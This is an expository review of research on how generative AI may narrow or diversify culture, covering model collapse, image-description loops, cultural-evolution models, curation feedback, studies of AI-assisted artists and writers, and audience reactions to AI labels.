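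The share of generated work in each batch does affect how long this takes. When that share is below half, halving the squared error of the estimated average takes about twice as much data, as it would with human work alone. At 60%, it takes about 2.4 times as much data, and at 90% it takes 32 times as much. Reimers and Waldfogel detected AI text in roughly 60% of new Amazon ebooks in 2025, though developers train on much more than ebooks.

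These results are reassuring about a model's overall accuracy but less so about rare content. A bell curve with the right average and spread also has the right proportion of unusual cases, but this isn't guaranteed for a collection of novels. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) reaches a similarly hopeful conclusion under standard assumptions. It also constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast, even though the original data remain in the training set.

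*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% of generated data can stop a model from improving as its data grow. This sounds much worse than the hopeful results but is compatible with them, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, some of which conflict with each other. They argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all the old data after each round, but they take the loss of rare content seriously.

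Rare content also matters most for culture. Turgeman and Tirer note that generative models have kept improving dramatically, so the feared general decline in quality hasn't happened. But a face generator could stop producing faces with glasses with little effect on its average score. Patel and colleagues found that recent models' answers were more alike than those of older ones, so models may be getting less varied while they improve. Training on generated text is only one possible reason for the greater similarity.

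Keeping human work in the data also helps less if people's own work becomes more uniform. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, call this the "curse of precision". In their mathematical model, creators rely more on a good AI model, so their work becomes more alike. Developers train on that work, and the AI model gets worse, even with a constant supply of new material from people. In Jo and Raghavan's experiments, texts that people wrote with a chatbot stayed more alike even after editing, which supports one step of this argument. Nobody has shown that the whole cycle is happening.

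### A loop of pictures and captions

A system can also lose variety without any retraining. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The generator made a picture from a short text, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the generator made the next picture from that description. Once started, the loop ran without human involvement.

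The researchers ran the loop from 100 starting texts, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. They used each text at seven levels of randomness, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each. One run began with a prime minister studying plans for a fragile peace deal, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room.

Most of the change happened in the first 20 rounds. The final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, city streets at night, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. Increasing the randomness made each step more variable but led to much the same subjects. Fortune's warning about cultural stagnation is based largely on this experiment.

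When Hintze and colleagues combined four image generators with four describers and ran each of the 16 pairs 40 times, the pictures again ended up in clusters of similar images. The choice of describer explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, while the choice of image generator explained 0.2%. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) describes a separate loop of this kind, run with pictures of people's emotions, in which successive images also became similar within a few rounds.

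The number 12 makes the result sound more extreme than it is. A rule of thumb for choosing the number of clusters would produce a number for any collection, and Hintze and colleagues don't report how many clusters the starting texts would have formed. Some of the 12 clusters are also broad. One contains both landscapes and animals, and another contains both food and domestic scenes.

The short descriptions probably caused some of the drift. Fifty words can't record everything in a picture, so the generator had to fill in the rest, which it tends to do with whatever is common in its training data. Hintze and colleagues tried longer descriptions but couldn't compare similarity scores between texts of such different lengths. Liu and Shu found the same problem in studies of online writing.

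People also lose detail when they pass things along a chain. In Frederic Bartlett's experiments, people retold stories from memory, and the stories drifted towards what the tellers already expected. In later experiments, people learned a mathematical relationship from one another, and the chains tended towards simple forms, such as a rising straight line, whatever the first person had seen. Hintze and colleagues didn't test human chains on their task, so their results don't show whether the models lost more variety than people would have.

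The experiment is therefore good evidence of how some AI systems' outputs change when nobody intervenes. It applies most directly to automated systems, such as one in which one model makes advertisements and another revises them. It applies less directly when a person rejects repetitive outputs, such as a third lighthouse, because that changes the loop.

### Copying the best

In the long run, the most important feedback may be among people. In cumulative cultural evolution, each generation copies the best earlier work and sometimes improves on it. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Henrich (2004) modeled this process to explain why people in Tasmania apparently lost useful skills.

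Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had hundreds more. Archaeologists have found bone tools from earlier periods in Tasmania, but none from about the last 3,000 years. They also think Tasmanians gave up fishing, although one researcher argues the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals.

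In Henrich's model, as in Zhong and colleagues' simulations, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A larger group makes more copies, so it is more likely to produce one that is better than the original, through luck, mistakes or experiment. A small group may never produce one, in which case its best work gets worse each time somebody copies it.

If *N* people copy, and they all learn in the same way, the best skill changes in each generation by an average of

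−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here α is the typical copying loss, and β measures how widely the copies vary. The formula assumes that copies follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail of good results. If α is 5 and β is 1, a group needs at least 84 people to make progress.

Zhong and colleagues added AI to this model. They call it a complement when people use it mainly for suggestions and a substitute when it does most of the work. The table uses their main assumptions about AI, that a complement cuts α by 20% and β by 5% and that a substitute halves both. The starting values of α = 5 and β = 1 are only illustrative.

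| Change from the previous best, in a group of 1,000 | No AI | Complement | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average copy | −4.4 | −3.5 | −2.2 |
| Best copy | +2.5 | +3.1 | +1.2 |
| Best skill after 10 generations | +25 | +31 | +12 |

In the model, the substitute gives the best average result in the first generation. It spreads because people tend to adopt the habits of others who do better work than they do, and substitute users usually do better. The disadvantage appears only in the best copy, which few people make but everyone in the next generation learns from.

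### How the habit spreads

The complement group took 18 generations to overtake the substitute group in simulations with different starting values (α = 1 and β = 0.5, again with 1,000 people). Zhong and colleagues ran each case 100 times, with 10% of people using AI at first.

The delay depends heavily on how slowly the habits spread. If everyone used AI from the start, then under the formula the complement group would be ahead by the second generation. With the same values, the best skill would rise by 2.74 per generation without AI, 2.76 with a complement and 1.37 with a substitute, so the complement's advantage over using no AI is only 0.02 per generation. A generation can also be short, since it is one round of copying. Henrich says it could be a season of work or a new age group.

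When everyone can learn from everyone else, substitute use of AI takes over whatever the starting mix. Zhong and colleagues tested whether separate groups could prevent this. They divided 1,000 simulated people into one group without AI, one with a few complement users and one with a few substitute users. In one run, where people learned mainly from their own group (a setting of 85%), complement use eventually spread to all three. The group that started with it had time to build up better work, and outsiders then copied its members. In a wider set of simulations, complement use took over reliably only when the setting was above about 90%.

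Something similar might happen in a music scene whose members learn mostly from one another and become known for work that outsiders want to imitate. But few artists now learn nine tenths of what they know from one closed group. Zhong and colleagues suggest that developers could help by training many specialised models on different data, so that groups stay distinct even if they all use AI.

### What could change the result

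In the model, AI only narrows the variation among copies and never supplies a better starting point, but a real tool might show people something none of them had thought of. If a substitute in the illustrative example raised the best skill once by an extra 20 points, the complement group, which gains 1.9 points more per generation, would need 11 generations to catch up. If the tool kept supplying large improvements, the complement group might never catch up.

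Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that systems such as AlphaGo, which found strong strategies in the board game Go, can guide people towards better ones. They also note that AI could let people complete more rounds in the same time. In the example, the substitute would match the complement if it made each round 2.5 times as fast.

Small groups could benefit too. With 50 people and the same starting values, the best skill falls by 0.5 per generation without AI. AI that acts as a complement turns this into a gain of 0.3, and AI that acts as a substitute cuts the loss to 0.3. A craft with only a few dozen practitioners might survive because of AI, even if the same tools slowed progress in a large field.

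The results also depend on the shape of the distribution. If the copies followed an ordinary bell curve with the same averages and standard deviations, the best skill in the example with 1,000 people would change by −0.3 per generation without AI, +0.5 with a complement and −0.1 with a substitute. The substitute would be slightly better than no AI, because a bell curve produces fewer exceptional copies for it to suppress.

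It is also hard to rank art on a single scale of skill. In reply to a critic, Henrich argued that his model covers knowledge as well as manual skills, and any other domain where people imitate the successful or prestigious and copy them imperfectly. Novelists do imitate successful novelists, but they disagree about who is best. A literature in which people copy fifty different novelists will keep some variety that would be lost if everyone copied the single best performer, as in Henrich's model.

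Zhong and colleagues say that their model lacks strong empirical support, and that even Henrich's original has rarely been tested directly. Their model is most useful for showing that a tool can raise the average and slow progress at the same time. It can't show how common this is.

### Lock-in

Feedback between people and models might also keep a culture from changing. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from those users. Eventually a set of ideas may become so dominant that contrary evidence hardly affects it.

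The cause is double counting. A user who hears their own opinion from a chatbot may take it as independent support. Suppose *N* − 1 people and one AI system estimate the same quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A belief that goes from one person to the AI and back reaches all *N* − 1 people, so it returns with a total weight of (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this is more than 1, repeated exchanges keep increasing the group's confidence, and it settles on a wrong answer even though everyone keeps receiving accurate evidence.

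With 100 people, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues caution that this doesn't make lock-in certain in very large groups, because people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows.

They also simulated 100 people with a small OpenAI model. In each round, an AI authority summarised everyone's opinions on a question, and the simulated people updated their views after reading the summary. Opinions converged on all four questions they tried. But the same model played all the people and the authority, and nobody received new evidence, so real groups may behave very differently.

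Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 838,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT, measuring the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. By their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three changes of model version that they could test. Over longer periods, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed heavy users individually, all six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

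Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might attract different questions for reasons unrelated to feedback. The study is also about beliefs, and art usually has no true answer for a group to miss. The closest equivalent would be a style that stays dominant because makers see it everywhere and assume audiences want it.

### Standing still or drifting

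Feedback might instead push a culture steadily in one direction. Suppose people share only the cutest tenth of all kitten pictures, and developers train the next image generator on those. If cuteness follows a bell curve, the average rises by about 1.75 standard deviations in one generation. Pictures that once looked extreme become normal, and the next ones must be even cuter to attract attention. The same could happen with symmetrical faces, dramatic skies or shocking plots.

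Choosing the top tenth also reduces the spread by nearly 60%, so the next step in this drift is much shorter. Unless something restores the spread, such as makers continuing to try new things, the drift stops about three standard deviations from where it began.

Sceptics can fairly object that artists and advertisers have always exaggerated whatever sells, and that clickbait and photo filters did so long before image generators. AI may only speed this up by letting people test far more variations. Exaggeration also has limits, since a kitten made ever cuter eventually stops looking like a kitten. Nobody has measured whether generative media have made any of these trends faster.

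Drift and loss of variety can also happen together. In Qiu and colleagues' simulations, opinions settled away from the middle. On one question, the simulated people's average opinion moved from near the centre of a 0-to-1 scale to around 0.9. Once the subject of Hintze and colleagues' pictures had settled, it usually stayed the same, but in runs of up to 1,000 rounds it sometimes changed suddenly to another generic subject, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*.

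Model collapse can also involve drift. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in one of Shumailov and colleagues' proofs, later models move far from the original data because their average wanders at random, while their spread shrinks towards zero. If each model learns from 100 outputs of the one before, after 100 generations the spread will typically have shrunk by about 40% and the average will have moved by roughly one original standard deviation.

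Falling variety alone therefore can't show whether a culture is stuck or drifting. A researcher would also have to track the average work from year to year, for example by averaging the embeddings of each year's book covers. An average that stops moving while variety falls would suggest lock-in, and one that keeps moving in the same direction would suggest drift.

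## What human selection and artistic direction add

People can interrupt the feedback between models and culture through curation, which only selects from a model's outputs, or through artistic direction, which changes what the model produces. The two can therefore affect variety differently.

Suppose an image generator draws a castle on 70% of fantasy covers and a dragon on the other 30%, and each author picks one cover from four. If every author prefers castles, 99% of the chosen covers will show one. If half the authors prefer dragons, only 62% will show a castle, and the chosen covers will be more varied than the generator's unselected output. Curation can therefore make a collection less varied or more varied, depending on whether people's tastes differ.

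Choosing among generated pictures can't produce the villain's kitchen if the generator never draws one unprompted. Even if one picture in a hundred showed a kitchen, an author would need to look at 69 for an even chance of seeing it. An author who has thought of the kitchen can ask for it in the prompt. Direction doesn't guarantee variety either, since a thousand authors may all ask for a cloaked figure.

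### One cover from start to finish

Human judgement can enter at several stages of making an image with AI. Suppose a novelist wants a cover for a book about a poisoner. The novelist chooses the villain's kitchen as the concept and collects pages from old seed catalogues and a photograph of a grandmother's stove as references. The novelist writes a prompt and supplies these pictures, and the generator fills in whatever they leave open, such as the light and the shape of the pots. Of the forty results, the novelist keeps one in which a plant is growing out of the kettle by mistake, then turns the plant into the poisonous one from chapter six and redraws its label by hand.

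The author directed the work by supplying the concept and references, and curated it by keeping one picture in forty. The revision was also direction, but it began with an accident that the author noticed while choosing. If the author had typed "fantasy cover" and picked a favourite from forty castles, that choice would have been the only human contribution.

*Gendered affective representations in AI-assisted music videos* lists much the same human contributions: prompts, reference images, decisions about what to keep, revision and post-production. Beginners already do some of this. The novice artists in *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) used various tools to gather references and test directions, and they worried that AI might limit their personal style.

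### Four million pictures

Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, looked for the combined effect of such decisions in more than four million works by over 53,000 artists on a large art-sharing site. They compared about 5,800 artists who had started using image generators, identified mainly from tags on their works, with artists who had not.

| After an artist adopted AI | Change relative to other artists |
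|---|---|
| Works posted | about 7 more in the first month and 15 more in the second, then a smaller lasting gain |
| Favourites per view | from 2% to 3% by the sixth month |
| Novelty of subject, average | fell |
| Novelty of subject, peak | rose, but at the edge of statistical significance |
| Visual novelty, average | fell |
| Visual novelty, peak | fell |

The researchers measured novelty of subject by having a program describe each picture in words and comparing the description with those of earlier works. For visual novelty, they compared the pictures themselves. The first measure would register the poisoner's kitchen, and the second would be more likely to register the seed-catalogue style. Average novelty is a work's mean distance from all the earlier works, and peak novelty is its distance from the one it least resembles. Higher peak novelty is weaker evidence of originality than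 it sounds, because even an ordinary portrait can be very far from an abstract splash of paint.

Artists who moved to more novel subjects tended to earn more favourites, whatever their earlier originality. The gains were largest for those whose pictures had been the most visually distinctive before AI, although these artists could lose favourites by making their visuals even stranger. Favourites were spread slightly more evenly among AI users than among artists who never adopted AI, though the difference could be due to chance. The two groups scored 0.794 and 0.807 respectively on the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one person has everything. By contrast, a study of music videos found that AI widened the gaps in performance and output between less and more able creators, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

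Zhou and Lee suggest that good ideas and good filtering may come to matter more than technical skill. They call this account of how artists work speculative because they saw only what artists published. In their data, someone who makes 200 pictures and posts the best three looks the same as someone who makes three and posts them all.

### New subjects and extra volume

Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, followed 31,076 artists from August 2021 to December 2023 and considered only subject matter. They treated each picture's description as a point in a five-dimensional space and drew the tightest boundary around all the points, like a rubber band around pins. The space already contained descriptions of 21,384 fine-art paintings, so a picture counted as new only if it formed a corner of the boundary beyond those paintings.

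The AI users' boundary began to grow faster than that of similar non-users after the October 2022 release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a free image model that people could modify. From February 2022 onwards, AI users contributed on average 2.2% more corner pictures than non-users, but they also posted far more pictures overall. When Zhou and colleagues randomly removed about 48% of the AI users' works to equalise output, AI users contributed 2.1% fewer corner pictures than non-users. Nearly doubling the output therefore added only about 4% more new subjects. The researchers found no sign that people and AI together discovered more than the extra volume would explain.

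Removing pictures at random may be a little unfair to AI users, because an artist who could post only half as many would choose which to keep, and might well pick the unusual ones.

More people also began contributing new subjects. Among artists who later used AI, the top tenth of contributors made nearly 35% of the corner pictures before AI. Their share grew after the image generator Midjourney came out, then fell to about 23% by late 2023, while the top tenth's share among non-users stayed above 30%. Artists who had explored little before AI raised their output most, while those who had already explored widely hardly raised theirs, perhaps because they remained as deliberate as before.

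The two studies suggest that visual style narrowed both on average and at the extremes. Subjects became less novel on average, but their outer range widened. That range can widen even while most pictures cluster near the middle, so the second study doesn't contradict the first. The second study also misses new combinations of familiar things. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Picasso's synthesis of Western and African art, which might not appear at the edge. Both studies cover early image models, and the artists in the second were mainly hobbyists.

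### One person in a chain of AI writers

How much AI narrows a collection may depend on when it enters the process, according to research cited in *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026). *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by controlling whether people or AI did each of six stages of a story: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. People did every stage of some stories, and GPT-4 Turbo did every stage of others. For the rest, people took one role (planning, writing, reviewing or revising) and AI did the others. The 333 participants contributed to 427 versions of stories, and another 227 people rated the creativity of these versions out of seven.

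Raters scored the all-AI stories higher than the all-human stories, with averages of 5.10 and 4.35. But the human stories were much more varied, with an average distance of 0.53 between stories on the same prompt, compared with 0.19 for the AI stories. For example, two separate AI chains produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

| Human role in an AI chain | Variety of final stories | Change in variety since the first draft |
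|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 | small rise |
| Revising | 0.40 | +0.23 |

(The paper's text attaches the figure of 0.40 to reviewing, but its other results show that it belongs to revising.)

First drafts were about equally varied whether a human wrote the plan or the draft, but after two rounds of AI revision, the stories with human plans were clearly more varied. The AI revisers mostly reworded and elaborated on what they received, so they tended to keep a plan's characters and events while replacing a writer's phrasing. The human writers had also started from an AI plan, which probably kept them close to its ideas.

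Human revision added the most variety, partly because no AI edited the stories after the last human revision. The human-revised stories had the lowest average creativity rating of the four groups, at 4.54, and Li and colleagues conclude that human revision reduces creativity somewhat. That conclusion is weakly supported, because the difference from the all-AI stories was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

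Stories that people reviewed and an AI revised were about as similar to one another as stories produced by AI alone. Reviewing is the role closest to curation, but these reviewers commented on a single story and never chose among several. The result shows that giving comments to an AI reviser adds little variety, but it doesn't show how much choosing among stories would add.

People in the all-human chains more often removed parts of a story or gave them a new purpose. One writer ignored the plan about an AI becoming conscious and described a young man sleeping on a bench. The next person turned this scene into an AI's first experience of having a body, and the creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. Farrell fears that culture will lose useful mistakes like this one.

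Li and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, at a low randomness setting that may have made its stories more alike. Raising the randomness or giving the model different personas made the all-AI stories more varied, though still less so than the human ones. The writers were not professionals, and each condition had fewer than 30 chains, so the ranking of the roles might not hold for novelists.

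### When everyone keeps the same style

Selection can narrow a culture if the chosen works train the next model. Midjourney shows four pictures for each prompt, and users pick the ones they want in higher resolution. Researchers have built a training dataset, JourneyDB, from the pictures that users picked. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when developers repeat this. If *p_t*(*x*) is the share of style *x* in the output of model *t*, and *r*(*x*) measures how much people like it, the next model's share is

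*p*_{t+1}(*x*) = *p_t*(*x*) × *e*^{*r*(*x*)} / (the average of *e*^*r* over the current output)

The formula is exact when people choose from a very large number of candidates. Suppose two styles start out equally common, and people keep the first 1.2 times as often as the second. The odds in favour of the first style are multiplied by 1.2 every round, reaching 1.2^20, or about 38 to 1, after 20 rounds. The odds grow more slowly when people choose from fewer candidates, because a set of two often contains only one style.

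| What each new model trains on | Share of the favoured style after 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Favourites from very many candidates | 97% |
| Favourites from sets of four | 94% |
| Favourites from sets of two | 86% |
| 90% favourites from very many candidates, 10% fresh human work | 77% |
| 50% favourites from very many candidates, 50% fresh human work | 54% |

The last two rows assume that human work stays evenly divided between the styles. Even a one-tenth share of such work keeps the weaker style from disappearing, but this protection weakens if human artists also start following the favoured style.

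When a model is repeatedly retrained on the outputs people select, styles disappear because people choose against them, which is not the case in model collapse. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, without fresh data, the output converges on the best-liked part of what the first model could already make. Average approval rises in every round until the remaining outputs are all equally well liked. A style that the first model couldn't produce never appears, however much people would have liked it.

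They tested this with a small image model and ten classes of picture, using a program in place of human choosers. When the program favoured aeroplanes, the model came to produce almost nothing else. In another test, the program favoured whichever pictures it could classify most confidently. This rule didn't target any particular class, but the numbers of pictures in each class still became increasingly unequal, because the program was more confident about some classes than others. When real pictures made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal and approval still rose.

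Mixed tastes can keep a rare style from disappearing, but the weaker the preferences, the larger the minority that must favour it. Suppose most people keep the first style *r* times as often as the second, while a minority, a fraction *s* of all choosers, does the reverse. When the second style is rare, the minority multiplies its share by *r* and the majority divides it by *r*. The style therefore recovers only when *sr* + (1 − *s*)/*r* is greater than 1, which means that *s* must exceed 1/(1 + *r*). The minority has to be more than 45% of choosers if *r* is 1.2, a mild preference, but only more than 25% if *r* is 3. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, analyse differing tastes more generally, with real data in each round, and find both stable and unstable cases.

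Tastes may also change in response to what people see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which users gradually come to prefer whatever the generator already produces. Without outside data, any style with a big enough early lead can take over, even if people did not originally like it best. If each round of training includes enough data from a fixed outside collection, the system always settles on the same mix of styles, wherever it started.

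All these results rest on the assumption that developers train on users' choices in every round. Real training data also include older works and material that nobody selected, so the results after 20 rounds are not a forecast.

### Whether taste becomes the scarce skill

If anyone can make a competent picture, judging which pictures are worth having might become the scarce skill. HKU Bulletin's *Artists' Dilemma* (2026) supports part of this argument. It reports on two studies in which AI helped artists reach a good standard quickly, but excellence and uniqueness were harder to achieve. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) cites research on firms where AI changed people's roles and skills without replacing them.

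*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes taste that is knowledge of best practice from taste that is more personal. An art director who knows what sells has the first kind, and if every publisher hired one, covers might become better and more alike. Only personal taste adds variety, because it differs from person to person.

The evidence also suggests that the ability to come up with ideas may be scarcer than the ability to choose well. In Zhou and Lee's data, novelty of subject predicted gains in favourites better than visual novelty did. In the writing experiment, human plans added variety, but comments did not. Neither study measured how well people choose among many outputs.

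Choosing well may get harder as the number of candidates grows. In the earlier bell-curve example, the best of *n* works was expected to be *m_n* standard deviations above average. If a person's judgement has a correlation of ρ with a work's true appeal, the work they pick is on average ρ × *m_n* standard deviations above. Someone who studies ten pictures carefully (ρ = 0.8) gains 0.8 × 1.54 = 1.23, while someone who skims a hundred (ρ = 0.4) gains 0.4 × 2.51 = 1.00, a worse result from ten times as many pictures. These correlations are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly judgement gets worse with volume. The lower rate of new subjects per picture among AI users could reflect hasty selection, but it could also reflect artists putting less thought into what to make.

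It is also unclear whether people can learn to choose well without making things themselves. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) describes an experiment in which 50 professional artists and 49 other people used an image generator to copy existing pictures and to create original ones. The researchers also expected the artists to be better at choosing among outputs, because they have practice in comparing images. But these artists had trained before image generators existed, so even a clear advantage wouldn't show what happens to people who only select. Many good editors have never written a novel, which suggests that making isn't strictly necessary, though they have usually spent years reading drafts and working out with authors what was wrong. A better test would have one group of beginners practice making pictures and another practice choosing them, then compare how well each group chooses.

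AI can already do some of the selecting. Ferbach and colleagues describe how a program trained on people's ratings of AI pictures helped to filter LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of images for training models. According to the documentation for those ratings, the raters were not diverse and came mostly from Western, educated and wealthy backgrounds. A program like this may predict average approval quite well. But if everyone uses the same one, the preferences it learned become the single shared taste in the formula, even if the people using it would have chosen differently. A selector trained on one person's past choices would preserve more of the differences between people, though it might reject a picture that would have changed that person's taste.

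## How audiences and makers push back toward variety

In the last section's example, a slightly favoured style came to make up 97% of a model's output because people never tired of it. In practice, a style often loses prestige once it is common and cheap to produce. A glossy castle that looked expensive in 2022 may look like a default setting a few years later, which gives an author who wants to seem serious a reason to ask for something else. Suppose people keep castle covers 1.2 times as often as covers in a rival style when each makes up half of the total, but this advantage shrinks as castles spread and disappears when they reach 70%. Castles then level off at 70%, and the rival style survives even if developers add no new human work to the training data. Competition between makers has a similar effect, but in this example the pressure comes from changing tastes.

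A culture may also resist sameness because people follow their own preferences as well as copying others. In *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture*, Acerbi and De Courson (2025) used mathematical models to study social influence and individual preferences together. They found that even weak preferences determine where the culture settles.

Suppose 90% of this year's covers show castles. Each year, 95% of authors copy a random cover from the year before, and the other 5% follow their own taste, choosing castles only 40% of the time. Copying preserves the existing mix on average, but the independent authors' choices gradually reduce the share of castles to 64% after 14 years and 45% after 45 years.

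This recovery is slow, and it depends on tastes that AI hasn't changed. If the independent authors had grown up surrounded by castles and chose them 80% of the time, the share would settle at 80%. If the copiers favoured whatever was already most common, a large early lead could last indefinitely.

### Trying not to sound like AI

Some writers say they already avoid words and punctuation that readers associate with AI. TechRadar's *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI* reports that 39% of more than 12,600 people surveyed by the AI vendor Use.AI said they had changed how they write for this reason. In *AI speak*, the researcher Levin Brinkmann calls this "avoidance speech" and gives "delve" and the em dash as examples.

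Published writing partly fits this account. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,262 papers from a leading conference on how people use computers. Use of "delve" rose from 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Intricate" and "realm" also rose and fell, but "underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 1.23.

Writers may have dropped "delve" because readers had learned to spot it. But developers also released new models in those years, and the counts would look the same if the newer models used the word less. Dashes don't fit the first explanation well. People often name them as a sign of AI writing, yet their use at the conference rose from 1.21 to 2.08 per 1,000 words between 2025 and 2026. Kosch and colleagues treat the size of that increase as provisional because it comes from a single year.

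They found little sign of lasting homogenisation. Vocabulary within the papers became more varied. The share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper rose slightly starting in 2021, before these writers could have used ChatGPT, and returned to its earlier level in 2026.

Words typical of language models have continued to spread elsewhere. In engineering abstracts, their use rose 82% above its earlier trend, according to *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026). *AI is changing how we write and speak* (Axios, 2026) reports that some of these words are also becoming more common in everyday conversation.

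Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, compared question-and-answer sites by how often people edited answers. AI vocabulary rose about 29% relative to similar ordinary words on the least edited third of sites and didn't change on the most edited third. The difference was mainly associated with how often people revised their own answers. Writers on the most edited sites may remove the words, or they may use AI less in the first place. Liu couldn't tell which, because the data don't show who used a model.

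Writers who all avoid the same words might end up with another shared style. For a master's thesis, *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, Mezeklieva (2026) set up chains of people who each edited a news article to make it sound more human, then passed it on. Each person had to make the text differ from the writing of a simulated model that had taken in the earlier edits. In every chain, the editors kept finding ways to do this through all the planned rounds, though they judged for themselves whether their changes worked.

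The vocabulary of the articles narrowed steadily. These editors tended to simplify, whereas groups that want to set themselves apart often invent new expressions. The measure covers variety within each article, so it doesn't show whether different people's articles became more alike.

### What an AI label changes

People usually rate a work lower when they think AI made it. In 16 experiments with about 27,000 participants, telling people that AI was involved lowered their ratings of creative writing by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The researchers tried making the AI seem more human and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably removed the penalty. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that the penalty applied even when AI had only helped a human author, and that people's sense that the writing was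 less authentic partly explained it.

Alwin de Rooij's meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, also found that bias against AI art had a small negative effect on viewers' emotional responses and a moderate one on the meaning they found in a work. The bias seemed strongest in online studies, so de Rooij plans to test it in museums and galleries, according to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*.

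In the survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents also said they would pay more for human work than for AI work, but two experiments with real money found no such premium.

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 Americans read the beginning of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half the readers that ChatGPT had written it and let the others believe that Brown had. Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, but they spent about as long on it and offered almost exactly as much money to read the ending. More than a third of all participants said they would pay more for human writing, but the label made no significant difference to their offers either.

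This is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems. Readers whose rating was one standard deviation higher offered about 4.8 cents more, so a rating 0.28 standard deviations lower would predict an offer only 1.3 cents lower, which is within the study's margin of error. The readers had also already started the story, whereas on Steam an AI label may do most of its harm by putting people off before they play.

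In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the question in a small market for computer games. Amateurs and creative professionals designed some of the games by instructing an AI coding agent, and an AI that wrote its own instructions made the others. In the first study, buyers were willing to pay an average of 47 cents to play an AI's game for at least a minute instead of a plain version, compared with 37 cents for an amateur's game. In a later study, buyers would also pay less for the professionals' games than for the AI's.

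Telling buyers whether a person or an AI had designed a game made no clear difference. Across the studies, the AI's games led by 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and by 6.0 cents when they did. But the human designers had also used AI, so buyers could not choose a game made without it. Someone who values handmade work may not care whether a person sent three messages to a coding agent. In the first study, buyers also judged at most four games each, so they had little chance to tire of recurring patterns in the AI's games.

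### When people don't know who made a work

People sometimes prefer AI work when they have to guess where it came from. In 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten asked its readers which of 50 pictures were made by a person and which by AI. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed answers from 11,123 people. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. AI pictures made up 52% of the test and 56% of people's favourites. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of those who did thought a person had made it.

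People tended to assume that their favourite picture was made by a human. They judged it human-made 77% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 55% of the time. The tendency was about equally strong for AI-made and human-made pictures.

Chen and colleagues found the same habit when they reanalysed an experiment with poems. The 230 readers rated ChatGPT's poems 5.30 out of 7 on average, and poems by human writers, including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, 4.18. The readers identified the source correctly only 47% of the time.

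The picture test was probably harder than everyday viewing, because people who make AI art supplied the AI pictures and the blogger removed any with obvious faults. Some people can recognise AI work far more reliably. Mezeklieva cites research in which five people who often used language models for writing identified the source of 299 of 300 articles by majority vote.

### Suspicion in book reviews

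Readers who dislike a book sometimes suggest that AI wrote it. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) studied 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. About 4.4% of the reviews suggested AI authorship. The rate was highest for books about generative AI, at 35% (13 of 37 reviews), followed by gardening books, at 5.7%.

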